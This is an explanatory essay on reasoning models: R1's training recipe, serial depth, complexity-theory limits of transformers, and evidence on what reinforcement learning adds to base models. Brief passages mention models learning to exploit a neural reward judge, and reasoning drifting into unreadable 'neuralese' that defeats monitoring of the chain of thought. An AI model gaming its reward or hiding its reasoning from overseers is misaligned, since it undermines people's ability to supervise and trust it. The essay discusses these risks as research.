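# Whether reasoning models will last, and how forecasts about them have fared

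## What a reasoning model is, and what it would mean for the approach to last

A reasoning model is a large language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning (learning from rewarded trial and error), to write out long working before it gives an answer. OpenAI introduced the approach to the public on 12 September 2024 with an early version of its o1 model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a rival of similar strength, along with a detailed account of its training. The strongest language models since then have been trained this way. Informed people disagree about whether that will continue, partly because they have different parts of the approach in mind.

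### One token at a time

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns the text so far into lists of numbers, passes these through a stack of layers, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This is called a forward pass. The software then picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. The longer text is the input for the next forward pass, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes.

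In a forward pass of a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, each layer processes every position in the text at once, and each position can draw on the ones before it. But within the pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so layer 9 can't use what layer 10 produces. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the tokens the model writes. Each written token goes back in at the first layer, so every layer can use it.

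Suppose a puzzle gives a starting number and two hundred operations, each applied to the result of the one before, with no shortcut through the list. A 60-layer network that must answer immediately has far too few layers to work through them all. If it can write down the result after each operation, each forward pass only has to compute one small step, and the text carries the result to the next pass. This written working is called the chain of thought, and Korbak and colleagues describe it as working memory.

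Serial depth measures the limit as the number of computing steps that must follow one another before the model writes something down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) borrows its measure from complexity theory. It treats a network's computation as a circuit of elementary operations with at most two inputs each. The network's depth is the number of operations along the longest path from input to output in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The paper also caps the circuit's size, since otherwise a gigantic lookup table would make everything shallow.

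Their toy example has one input, two hidden layers of four units, and one output. The first layer multiplies and then applies a simple cut-off function, which takes two steps. The second takes four steps: one to multiply, two to add four numbers (because two pairs can be added at the same time), and one to apply the cut-off again. The output takes three more to multiply and add, bringing the total to nine. Because numbers can be added in pairs, making a layer wider adds few steps. Adding four numbers takes two steps, and adding 1,024 takes only ten.

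Nobody has a practical way of finding the shallowest circuit for a real language model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues settle for upper bounds. For Google's open Gemma 3 models they get 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. Twenty-seven times the parameters bought about 2.6 times the depth. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different counting rules, so their figures do not line up with the Gemma ones, but they offer a handy approximation for a standard transformer:

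depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d the width of the network, S the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. For 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160 steps. Doubling the width adds 240 steps, doubling the length of the text adds 60, and doubling the number of layers doubles the total.

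Each written token counts as a break, so a model that reasons in text has the same serial depth over a fifty-thousand-token answer as over a single forward pass. Sheffield and colleagues found that serial depth in openly released models has grown slowly in recent years. Developers instead got longer computations by having models write more. However, serial depth is an upper bound on the sequential work a network could do without writing, and a trained network may do much less.

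### Computing at the time of the answer

Test-time compute is the computing a model uses to answer a question, rather than the computing used to train it. It increases when the model writes a longer chain of thought or answers the same question many times. Researchers had tried both before o1, with modest success. According to lecture slides from Stanford (2026), Minerva, an earlier mathematics model, went from 33.6% to 50.3% on a standard set of problems when researchers took the most common answer among many attempts, but the gain from this voting levels off before a hundred attempts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that models like the original GPT-4 showed sharply diminishing returns when users merely prompted them to think for longer.

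o1 did better on this score. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported results on the AIME, a fifteen-question exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o, the company's previous model, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when the commonest of 64 answers counted, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000.

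The best-known part of the o1 announcement was a pair of charts showing the model's accuracy on the AIME rising steadily each time computing power is multiplied by a fixed amount. One chart varies the compute used for reinforcement learning during training, and the other varies test-time compute. Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* argues that the same proportional increase in compute improves accuracy much less in training than at test time. By his reading, a hundredfold increase in training compute took o1 from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in test-time compute typically takes a model from 20% to 80%. Getting that second improvement from training alone would, on the same reading, take a 10,000-fold increase. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the returns to reinforcement learning might be higher than this comparison suggests.

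A later OpenAI chart extended the training curve to o1's successor, o3, which used ten times as much computing. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* points out that the axis very likely counts reasoning training only. The earliest o1 version on the chart used a ten-thousandth of o3's computing and still scored around 25%, which would be hard to explain if the figure included pre-training. So the charts are evidence of what happens when a developer adds reinforcement learning to an existing model, but they don't show how good that model had to be in the first place.

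### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI's announcement only outlined o1's training, but DeepSeek published a recipe that outsiders could study, and it is surprisingly simple. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a base model, a network with no training beyond pre-training on text. Their base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They put each question in a short template with instructions to write the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another, but no advice on how to reason.

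At each training step, the model attempted 32 questions, 16 times each. The questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and the team chose ones whose answers a program could check. A mathematical result had to match the reference answer, and code had to pass a set of tests. The team excluded mathematical proofs because it had no dependable way to grade them. The model received a reward for correct answers and for keeping to the format. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The team avoided using a second neural network as a judge on these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit such a judge's weaknesses over a long training run.

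The reward then becomes a signal by comparison within the group. For each attempt the algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), computes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If 15 are right, each correct attempt gets only +0.26 and the one failure gets −3.9. If all are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method depends on questions that the model solves sometimes but not always.

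Training then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less so. The formula limits how much any single update can gain from shifting a token's probability. It also penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which the team refreshed every 400 steps. An older algorithm, PPO, needs another network to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt. Guo and colleagues argue that such predictions are especially poor for long reasoning, where later text often overturns what came earlier.

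The training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, and produced a model called R1-Zero. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with voting. Its answers grew longer throughout training, reaching thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. Attempts that happened to include a check or a fresh start were probably right more often, so training made them more likely. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

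The most quoted detail, the sudden spread of "wait" late in training, may partly reflect a higher limit on answer length rather than a discovery by the model. The spread began after step 8,000. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they attribute a jump in both length and accuracy to that change. The base model had also seen reasoning before this training began, since its pre-training text included a good deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

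R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make a product of it the team went through several more stages:

1. They fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which human annotators and another model had rewritten from R1-Zero's output.
2. They ran reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. They collected about 600,000 correct reasoning samples from that model, added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual answers and the like, and fine-tuned on the lot.
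4. They finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

The first of these changes, fine-tuning on the readable examples, lowered the model's score on the AIME to 59.0%, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples. The reinforcement learning that followed raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. R1 also scored 83.3% on a test of following formatting instructions, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero. When the team tested the language reward separately on a smaller model, it slightly lowered performance on programming, but they kept it because it made the output easier to read.

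Excluding the base model, all of this took 147,000 hours of graphics-processor time, worth about $294,000 at rental prices. Epoch AI's essay cites an earlier outside estimate of around $1 million for the reinforcement learning and compares it with the tens of millions of dollars that leading companies often spend on pre-training one model. On either figure, reasoning training initially cost far less than pre-training, and spending on it had much room to grow.

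### Four claims in one

o1 and R1 brought several things into use together, and "reasoning models will last" may refer to any of them. Four claims are worth keeping apart:

1. More computing at answer time keeps paying (the compute claim).
2. Reinforcement learning is how models learn to use that computing (the training claim).
3. The computing passes through written text (the text claim).
4. Reasoning models stay a separate kind of product (the product claim).

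Any one of these claims could fail while the others held. The compute claim would fail if accuracy on the tasks people care about stopped rising after, say, two thousand reasoning tokens. Developers might still use reinforcement learning to teach models to write that many tokens, and might still sell the result under its own name, but o1's test-time curve would have gone flat. Accuracy from voting among many answers has already levelled off in this way. R1 shows a minor form of the problem too, since Guo and colleagues report that it overthinks simple questions.

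DeepSeek gave a partial counterexample to the training claim in the same paper. The company fine-tuned six smaller models from other companies on R1's roughly 800,000 samples, without reinforcement learning. These models learned by imitation to write long chains of thought, and they benefit from them. If imitation became the usual method, models would still reason at length in text, but reinforcement learning would play only a minor role. The counterexample is only partial because the samples came from a model that was itself trained with reinforcement learning.

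The text claim fails if the intermediate steps stop being words. A developer can take the network's final internal state, a long list of numbers, and feed it straight back in as the next input without choosing a token. Test-time compute could still help as much as before, and rewards for correct answers could still shape its use, but serial depth would be far greater. By the rule of Sheffield and colleagues, the 60-layer network above stays at 5,160 serial steps however much it writes, but feeding its internal state back a thousand times would raise that to more than five million. Looped transformers are a milder departure. They run the same layers several times per token, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses this design.

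A chain of thought might consist of ordinary tokens and still drift into a private shorthand that no person can follow. Korbak and colleagues warn that heavier reinforcement learning could cause this. Sheffield and colleagues still count garbled reasoning as text, because they want a measure that can be settled from a model's design before the model is trained. The text claim follows their usage, so it covers whether a model reasons in text, even if people can't read that text. Readability is a separate question, and it is the one that matters to those who hope to supervise AI systems by reading their reasoning.

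The product claim is the easiest to imagine failing while the others hold. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* announcement introduced a model that could either answer directly or reason first, and called reasoning "an integrated capability of frontier models rather than a separate model entirely". Both modes had the same price per token. If every company does the same, the phrase "reasoning model" may drop out of use because the technique has become standard.

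Those who expect reasoning models to last tend to mean that models will keep using extra compute to answer questions. *o1 a technical primer* presents test-time scaling as a new frontier of the "bitter lesson", an old maxim of AI research that general methods that exploit more computing win in the end. Epoch AI's essay treats reasoning models as a continuation of earlier trends and expects further ways of using compute on answers to follow, such as having many models work on a problem together. Those who expect a passing stage mostly mean that models will not keep reasoning in text alone. A scenario quoted in *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* has the written scratchpad supplemented by "neuralese", reasoning carried in the network's internal numbers, and likens today's models to a person with short-term memory loss who must keep writing things down. *What is neuralese?* acknowledges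 that the benefits have not been demonstrated but sees no reason for companies to stop at half-measures. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reports the same worry among safety researchers, some of whom think that competition will push companies to give up readable reasoning for performance. Ord has a different doubt. He thinks that further large increases in reinforcement learning will soon be impractical, and that most future gains from this approach will have to come from models writing many more reasoning tokens, which adds to the cost of every answer.

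## Theory: why hard problems need intermediate steps

The case for chain of thought rests on a mathematical argument. A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so for some problems, any given network will fail on large enough instances unless it writes out intermediate steps. Complexity theorists have worked out which problems these are and how much writing out steps helps. Their theorems are good evidence that hard problems take many sequential steps, but much weaker evidence that the steps must be text.

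### Shuffling five cups

Five cups stand in a row, and the problem is to find where each cup ends up after a list of n shuffles. Five digits describe each shuffle by giving the new places of the cups now in places 1 to 5. For example, 23145 moves the first cup to place 2, the second to place 3 and the third to place 1, and leaves the other two where they are. Suppose the list is 23145, 12453, 23451, 21435.

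The obvious method is to keep a running result. The first two shuffles together make 24153 (the cup in place 2, for instance, goes to 3 and then to 4). Adding the third gives 35214, and adding the fourth gives 45123. This takes three combinations, and each one after the first needs the result of the one before. A model can do this by writing down every running result. Each forward pass then combines the last result with the next shuffle, which takes the same few layers however long the list is.

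The shuffles have to stay in order, but they can be grouped in any way. The first two make 24153, the last two make 14352, and those two results combine to give 45123 again. This still takes three combinations, but the first two can happen at the same time. With 1,024 shuffles, the running method takes 1,023 rounds and the pairing method takes ten. A stack of layers can do the pairing without writing out intermediate steps if it has enough layers for all the rounds.

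*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a network of fixed depth can answer a yes-or-no question about the result, such as whether every cup is back where it started, after writing n + 1 tokens. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a network with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can answer such a question at once.

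| Shuffles | Tokens, if the depth is fixed | Layers, if the network writes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 | 21 |
| 1,024 | 1,025 | 45 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,577 | 85 |

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

These figures are sufficient, but they may not be necessary. To show that something has to grow with n, theorists compare a forward pass with a circuit, this time one whose gates may read any number of inputs. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits solve with the same depth for every n and a size that grows no faster than some power of n. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, the circuits may use majority gates, which test whether more than half of their inputs are 1 and so make counting easy. Attention mostly computes sums across positions, and a few levels of these gates can do that for an input of any length. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026)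 reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

Composing shuffles of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates and a depth proportional to log n. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as is widely conjectured, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can handle shuffle lists of every length in one pass, however it is trained. Five is the smallest number of objects for which this holds, because with four or fewer the problem breaks down into pieces that a TC⁰ circuit can solve by counting.

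The result depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers. TC⁰ is the limit when each number has about log n bits. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes a fixed number of bits, as in real hardware, with rounding after every addition. A forward pass then falls inside AC⁰, which has no majority gates. This limit doesn't depend on a conjecture, because mathematicians proved long ago that AC⁰ circuits can't even tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones.

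*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) avoids the conjecture in another way and gives the first unconditional limit for decoder-only transformers with any constant number of layers. An L-layer network can't apply L functions in sequence if

heads × width × bits per number ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

For two layers and an input of a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.06. No real network is that small, so the theorem is a proof of principle with no bearing on practice.

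Most of these limits also concern the worst case, so they would hold even if a network failed on only one list in a billion. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead study the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on random inputs. For the 60 shuffles of five cups that consist of an even number of swaps, that accuracy falls to chance, 1 in 60, as the list grows. At log precision, this result still depends on the conjecture, because proving the result unconditionally would prove the conjecture too. Four-layer networks trained to write out the running results solved every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. They also tried another set of 60 moves in which order doesn't matter, like turns of a minute hand. Networks with no chain of thought still solved that version at length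 128, because counting was enough.

### What written tokens add

Write CoT(t) for the problems that some transformer can solve by writing t tokens before its answer, where t may depend on n. The main theorem in the 2023 paper by Merrill and Sabharwal is

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard formal model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. SPACE(t) is the set it can solve with about t cells of memory. So with t tokens, a transformer can do at least what a Turing machine can do in t steps, and at most what one can do with about t cells of memory. A separate bound is that a Turing machine can simulate the transformer in roughly t² + n² steps.

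The proof of the first half shows how a transformer can act as a Turing machine. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions it moved. To take the next step, the transformer adds up the past moves to work out the machine's current place on its tape, finds the latest token that records a symbol written there, and applies the machine's rules.

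Li and colleagues' version uses circuits. In their notation,

SIZE[T] ⊆ CoT[T, log n, 1]

which means that T written tokens, a width of about log n and a constant number of bits are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates. Each token is the output of one gate. Once the network has written that output down, the next pass can read it as an input, so the depth used so far no longer counts against it.

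| Tokens written | About log n bits per number | Fixed number of bits |
|---|---|---|
| none | inside TC⁰ | inside AC⁰ |
| about log n | still inside TC⁰ | still inside AC⁰ |
| about n | all regular languages | all regular languages |
| up to any fixed power of n | exactly P | exactly P/poly |

Regular languages are the yes-or-no questions that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can answer in one pass over the input, and the cups are an example. P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of n. P/poly also allows a different circuit for each input length.

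The log₂ n tokens in the second row don't help because a wide circuit can try all the possible chains at once and keep the one that is consistent. Ten binary tokens, for example, can form only 1,024 chains. In general, log₂ n binary tokens can form only n chains, while n tokens can form 2ⁿ, which is too many to try.

The positive results assume slightly idealised networks. In the Turing machine proof, attention splits its weight evenly among the best-matching positions, a position can't attend to itself, and each layer can normalise a chosen part of its input. The upper limits in the 2023 paper don't depend on these three features. Li and colleagues allow different parameters for each input length.

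A larger gap is that the proofs show only that suitable parameters exist. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that training may not find them, and an experiment by He and colleagues suggests how this can happen. They trained networks to write only every second running result, or every fourth, and so on, and none of these networks ever did better than chance. Too little depth can hardly be the reason, since four-layer networks trained without a chain of thought could track about 30 shuffles in a single pass.

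Training with written steps helps when the steps are complete. Li and colleagues checked whether this was only because such examples contain more information. They trained networks without a chain of thought to predict the running result at every position, which gave them the same information as the networks that wrote out their steps. On shuffles of five objects, the shallow networks without a chain of thought mostly stayed near 20% accuracy, the rate for guessing one of five.

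### A few more layers go a long way

The formula 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 also shows how long a list a network of a given depth could handle in one pass. A 32-layer network could handle 64 shuffles, and an 80-layer network 262,144. (The 2025 paper leaves out the rounding and quotes 107 and 440,000.) Fixed depth does limit the length of the list, but for this kind of problem the limit may be beyond any list that a user would type in.

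Following pointers works in much the same way. Suppose each entry in a list points to another entry, and the task is to follow the trail for k hops. The first round computes where two hops lead from every entry, the next round four, then eight. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove for a task of this kind that a depth proportional to log k is necessary and sufficient for an efficient transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal prove a similar result for deciding whether a route connects two points on a map. By their count, 80 layers are enough for a map of 2.1 billion points. However, their construction pads the input with n³ blank tokens for a map of n points, which would be about 10²⁸ tokens for a map of that size.

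They then tested how much depth trained networks need, using 100 million lists of the 60 even shuffles. The longest list that a network could handle with 95% accuracy followed the rule

layers ≈ 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

so doubling the list took about five more layers. Doubling the width of a six-layer network, by contrast, added only about seven shuffles. The constants probably depend a good deal on the training. By this rule eight layers should track about 31 shuffles, but the eight-layer networks of He and colleagues tracked about 110.

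The same paper argues that repeating layers is a more efficient use of extra computing than writing tokens. A network can solve the cup problem with about log n repetitions, but with log n written tokens it stays inside TC⁰. The comparison slightly favors repetition, because each repetition updates every position in the text and so does far more work than adding one token.

Adding layers also has limits. A network whose depth grows with log n can't solve the hardest problems in P unless NC = P, which would mean that every problem in P has a fast parallel solution. These hardest problems include working out the output of an arbitrary circuit and checking whether a set of simple if-then rules contradicts itself. A long enough chain of thought can solve them, but a looped network would have to repeat its layers far more than log n times.

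### Training the steps away

A network can sometimes learn by writing out its steps and then stop writing them. In implicit chain-of-thought training, the examples first show all the working, which the trainers gradually remove until only the question and answer remain. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that this can work.

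The puzzle has n inputs, each +1 or −1. The answer is the product of the inputs at k secret positions, where k is a fixed share of n. Earlier work showed that standard gradient-based training can't learn this from a reasonable number of questions and answers alone. A guess that gets all but one of the secret positions right does no better than chance, so getting closer to the right positions doesn't reduce the error. The puzzle becomes learnable when the model works through intermediate steps. It multiplies the k secret inputs in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs until one product is left, and each small product is easy to learn by itself.

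With 16 secret positions, the working has levels of eight, four, two and one products. The trainers first show the network every level, then blank out the lowest remaining one at each later stage, and another layer of the network takes over computing it. By the theorem, a network with log₂ k layers can learn the whole task in log₂ k stages, with one update per stage and somewhat more than n² examples for each. The error then shrinks almost exponentially as n grows. In an experiment with 30 inputs and 16 secret positions, a four-layer network was 100% accurate without written steps by the end of training.

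To make the proof possible, Huang and colleagues simplified the network heavily:

- Training changes only the attention weights, and these depend on a token's position but not on its content.
- A fixed function replaces the usual feed-forward layers.
- Every weight is rounded to the nearest whole number after each update.
- The connections between layers follow the levels of the multiplication tree from the start.

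The network has to discover which inputs matter, but its designers have already organised the work for it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary language tasks have no such tree to guide the removal of steps.

The choice of puzzle limits the result even more. Multiplying signs isn't inherently serial, because one can count the minus signs and check whether the total is even. Li and colleagues found that a single layer can learn the version without secret positions. The written steps in Huang and colleagues' proof therefore help the network learn something a shallow network could already compute. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) analyses training on k functions applied in turn, and there too the number of layers grows with k, as 1 + log₂ k. For inherently serial problems, He and colleagues prove that no training method can compress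 the reasoning into a fixed number of tokens or latent steps.

### Serial steps without words

None of these proofs requires the tokens to be words. In Li and colleagues' construction, the chain of thought is a string of zeros and ones, with one digit for each gate, and a person would learn very little from reading it. The network only has to feed the result of each pass into the next, as many times as the problem requires. Feeding back its internal state or looping its layers would also work.

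Doubling the length of a long text barely changes the serial depth of a standard transformer, but it nearly doubles that of a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each token to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that the serial depth of a recurrent network with L layers and width d grows as (L + S) log d for a text of S tokens.

DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model, improves a draft over as many as 48 passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its serial depth at up to 608,016 if the intermediate drafts don't count as readable, but at only 23,571 if they do. It gives 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary Gemma model. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 passes, so the largest figure should be about a third as big. Because even 48 passes is a fixed number, the model would still fail on a long enough list of shuffles.

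The theorems don't settle how much serial depth everyday tasks need. Planning may need a lot. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve a standard formal version of planning under uncertainty. But nobody has shown how much of programming or mathematics needs similar depth. When He and colleagues replaced the chain of thought of Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, with filler, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by 82 percentage points. This model therefore relies heavily on its written reasoning, but a deeper network, or one trained from the start to work without writing, might lose much less.

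## Experiments on what reinforcement learning adds to a base model

Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero far better at the AIME. Some researchers think RLVR produces such gains by teaching a model to solve problems it could not solve before. Others think the base model could already solve them occasionally, and that training only makes it do so more often. The training claim depends partly on who is right. If reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably, then better pre-training, imitation or a better way of sampling answers might produce the same gains. If it keeps adding new abilities, it will be much harder to replace.

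### Many attempts at the same problem

The usual test gives the base model and the model trained with reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem, then compares their pass@k. This is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right, averaged over all the problems in the test. For a problem where each attempt succeeds with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one in 30% of attempts and the harder one in 2%. Training raises the success rate on the easier problem to 90% but lowers it to zero on the harder one.

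| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly three times as accurate as the base model with one attempt, but the base model does much better with a hundred because it still has a chance of solving the harder problem.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared open base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained with RLVR on mathematics. Both versions got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. On all six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter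 base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In one of the researchers' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Because a model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes hit on the right number by luck, Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school mathematics problems that each model had solved. Both had solved 25, with at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. The same crossover appeared on programming problems, where a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by chance.

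They also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found that these were among its most likely outputs. This check covered only two problems, so it is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves. In contrast, a model trained to imitate R1's output had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k. So a small model can acquire new reasoning patterns, but in these experiments they came from a stronger teacher model.

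Most of these base models had never been trained to reason at length. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) examined twenty released models whose starting models had already had such training, and split each gain in accuracy into finishing, reliability and reach. Finishing means answering before the token limit. Reliability means being right more often once finished. Reach is the number of problems that the trained model solves and the starting model gets wrong in all eight of its attempts, minus the number for which the reverse is true. Where the starting model often ran out of tokens, most of the change came from finishing. Where it had enough tokens, the gain came mainly from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, by resampling or reading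 the answers, and just 3.5% of these wins held up.

Even so, reliability matters a lot. A user usually gets one answer per question, and the base model's 256 attempts are useful only to someone who can tell which one is right. RLVR could therefore remain in use for years even if it never teaches a model anything new, provided that no cheaper method delivers the same reliability.

### Longer and broader training

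The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025). According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the NVIDIA team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, or 16,000 GPU-hours. The team controlled how varied the model's output was, to keep it from settling too early on a few habits, and limited drift much as DeepSeek had. They reported that the model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) notes that it did so on tasks where the base model had been poor, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

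Later work also found that the starting point matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and gave it up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On BoxNet, a task from the same collection as ProRL's puzzles, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On the 2024 AIME, pass@1 rose but pass@1024 fell, which was the most common pattern overall. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of change on one coding benchmark.

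But Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that a rise in pass@1024 doesn't prove that the model learned something new. Suppose the base model uses the right strategy once in 10,000 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, it will find that strategy about 10% of the time. If training makes the strategy a hundred times as frequent, the model will find it almost every time, even though the base model already had it. The dispute is partly about what counts as "already in the base model", since a solution that turns up once in 10,000 attempts is of little use to anyone who wants the answer.

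An average can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total fell. Yang's reach is also a net figure and could hide similar gains, although few of the individual wins that Yang checked held up.

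Training sometimes fails to discover new behaviour because GRPO learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) finds, in a toy world, that the outcome depends on the expected number of groups of attempts that contain a success with the new behaviour. Training strengthens old habits when this number is below a threshold, but above it the model learns the new behaviour and applies it widely. The paper has not tested this on a language model, but the finding fits what happened after ProRL. According to *BroRL* (2025), a follow-up, ProRL's progress stalled after 3,000 steps. With 16 attempts per problem, further training moved the average mathematics score from 61.69 to 62.08 and then back to 62.02. With 512 attempts per problem, it reached 62.85 in 134 steps. A problem that the model solves once in 200 attempts yields at least one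 success in 8% of groups of 16, but in 92% of groups of 512. Still, an improvement of about one point is small for such a large change in method.

Other methods of reaching rare successes have done better. *RL Grokking Recipe* trained a model in stages on a family of synthetic programming problems and reached a 100% pass rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the training objective, and in most of its settings pass@k stayed above the base model's even at very large k. On the 2025 AIME, with 4,096 attempts per question, its model solved three problems that neither the base model nor the GRPO-trained model solved. The base model assigned those solutions very low probabilities, whereas Yue and colleagues had found the opposite for the solutions they examined. Three problems is a small sample, but this result is among the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning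 can add new ability.

*KARL* (2026) reports a large effect when the model searches for information over many turns. The trained model did better with two attempts than its base did with sixteen. Sixteen is a small number for this comparison, since the crossovers Yue and colleagues found often came at higher numbers of attempts. But they had also suggested that interaction over many turns might be what RLVR lacked.

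A different line of work asks whether reinforcement learning can join known skills into new ones:

- In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) it could. A model that already had the component skills stayed ahead of its starting point even at 512 attempts, while one without them gained only at small k.
- In *OMEGA* (2025) it mostly could not. Models became good at each of two mathematical skills and still failed on problems that needed both.
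- *Select and Improve* (2026) trained on chains of three to five sub-problems. The model improved a lot if it had earlier seen some two-part chains, and not at all if it had seen none, although it could do every part.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning can extend an ability well beyond its level in the base model, but only if earlier training has already given the model some of that ability.

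### Which tokens make the difference

If a base model already has most of the skills, a few nudges at the right moments might be enough to make it reason well. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by building a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds of step, based on the model's internal activity during each sentence. For each kind they computed a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its internal state. The base model then wrote the answers. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the researchers used the reasoning model's internal state to choose which vector to add.

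For four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model while steering only 5–12% of tokens. For four models trained by imitating R1, they recovered about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities the base model already has, while imitation adds new ones. This matches the contrast that Yue and colleagues drew from pass@k. However, all four reinforcement-trained models belong to one family, Open-Reasoner-Zero, and the benchmarks were fairly easy.

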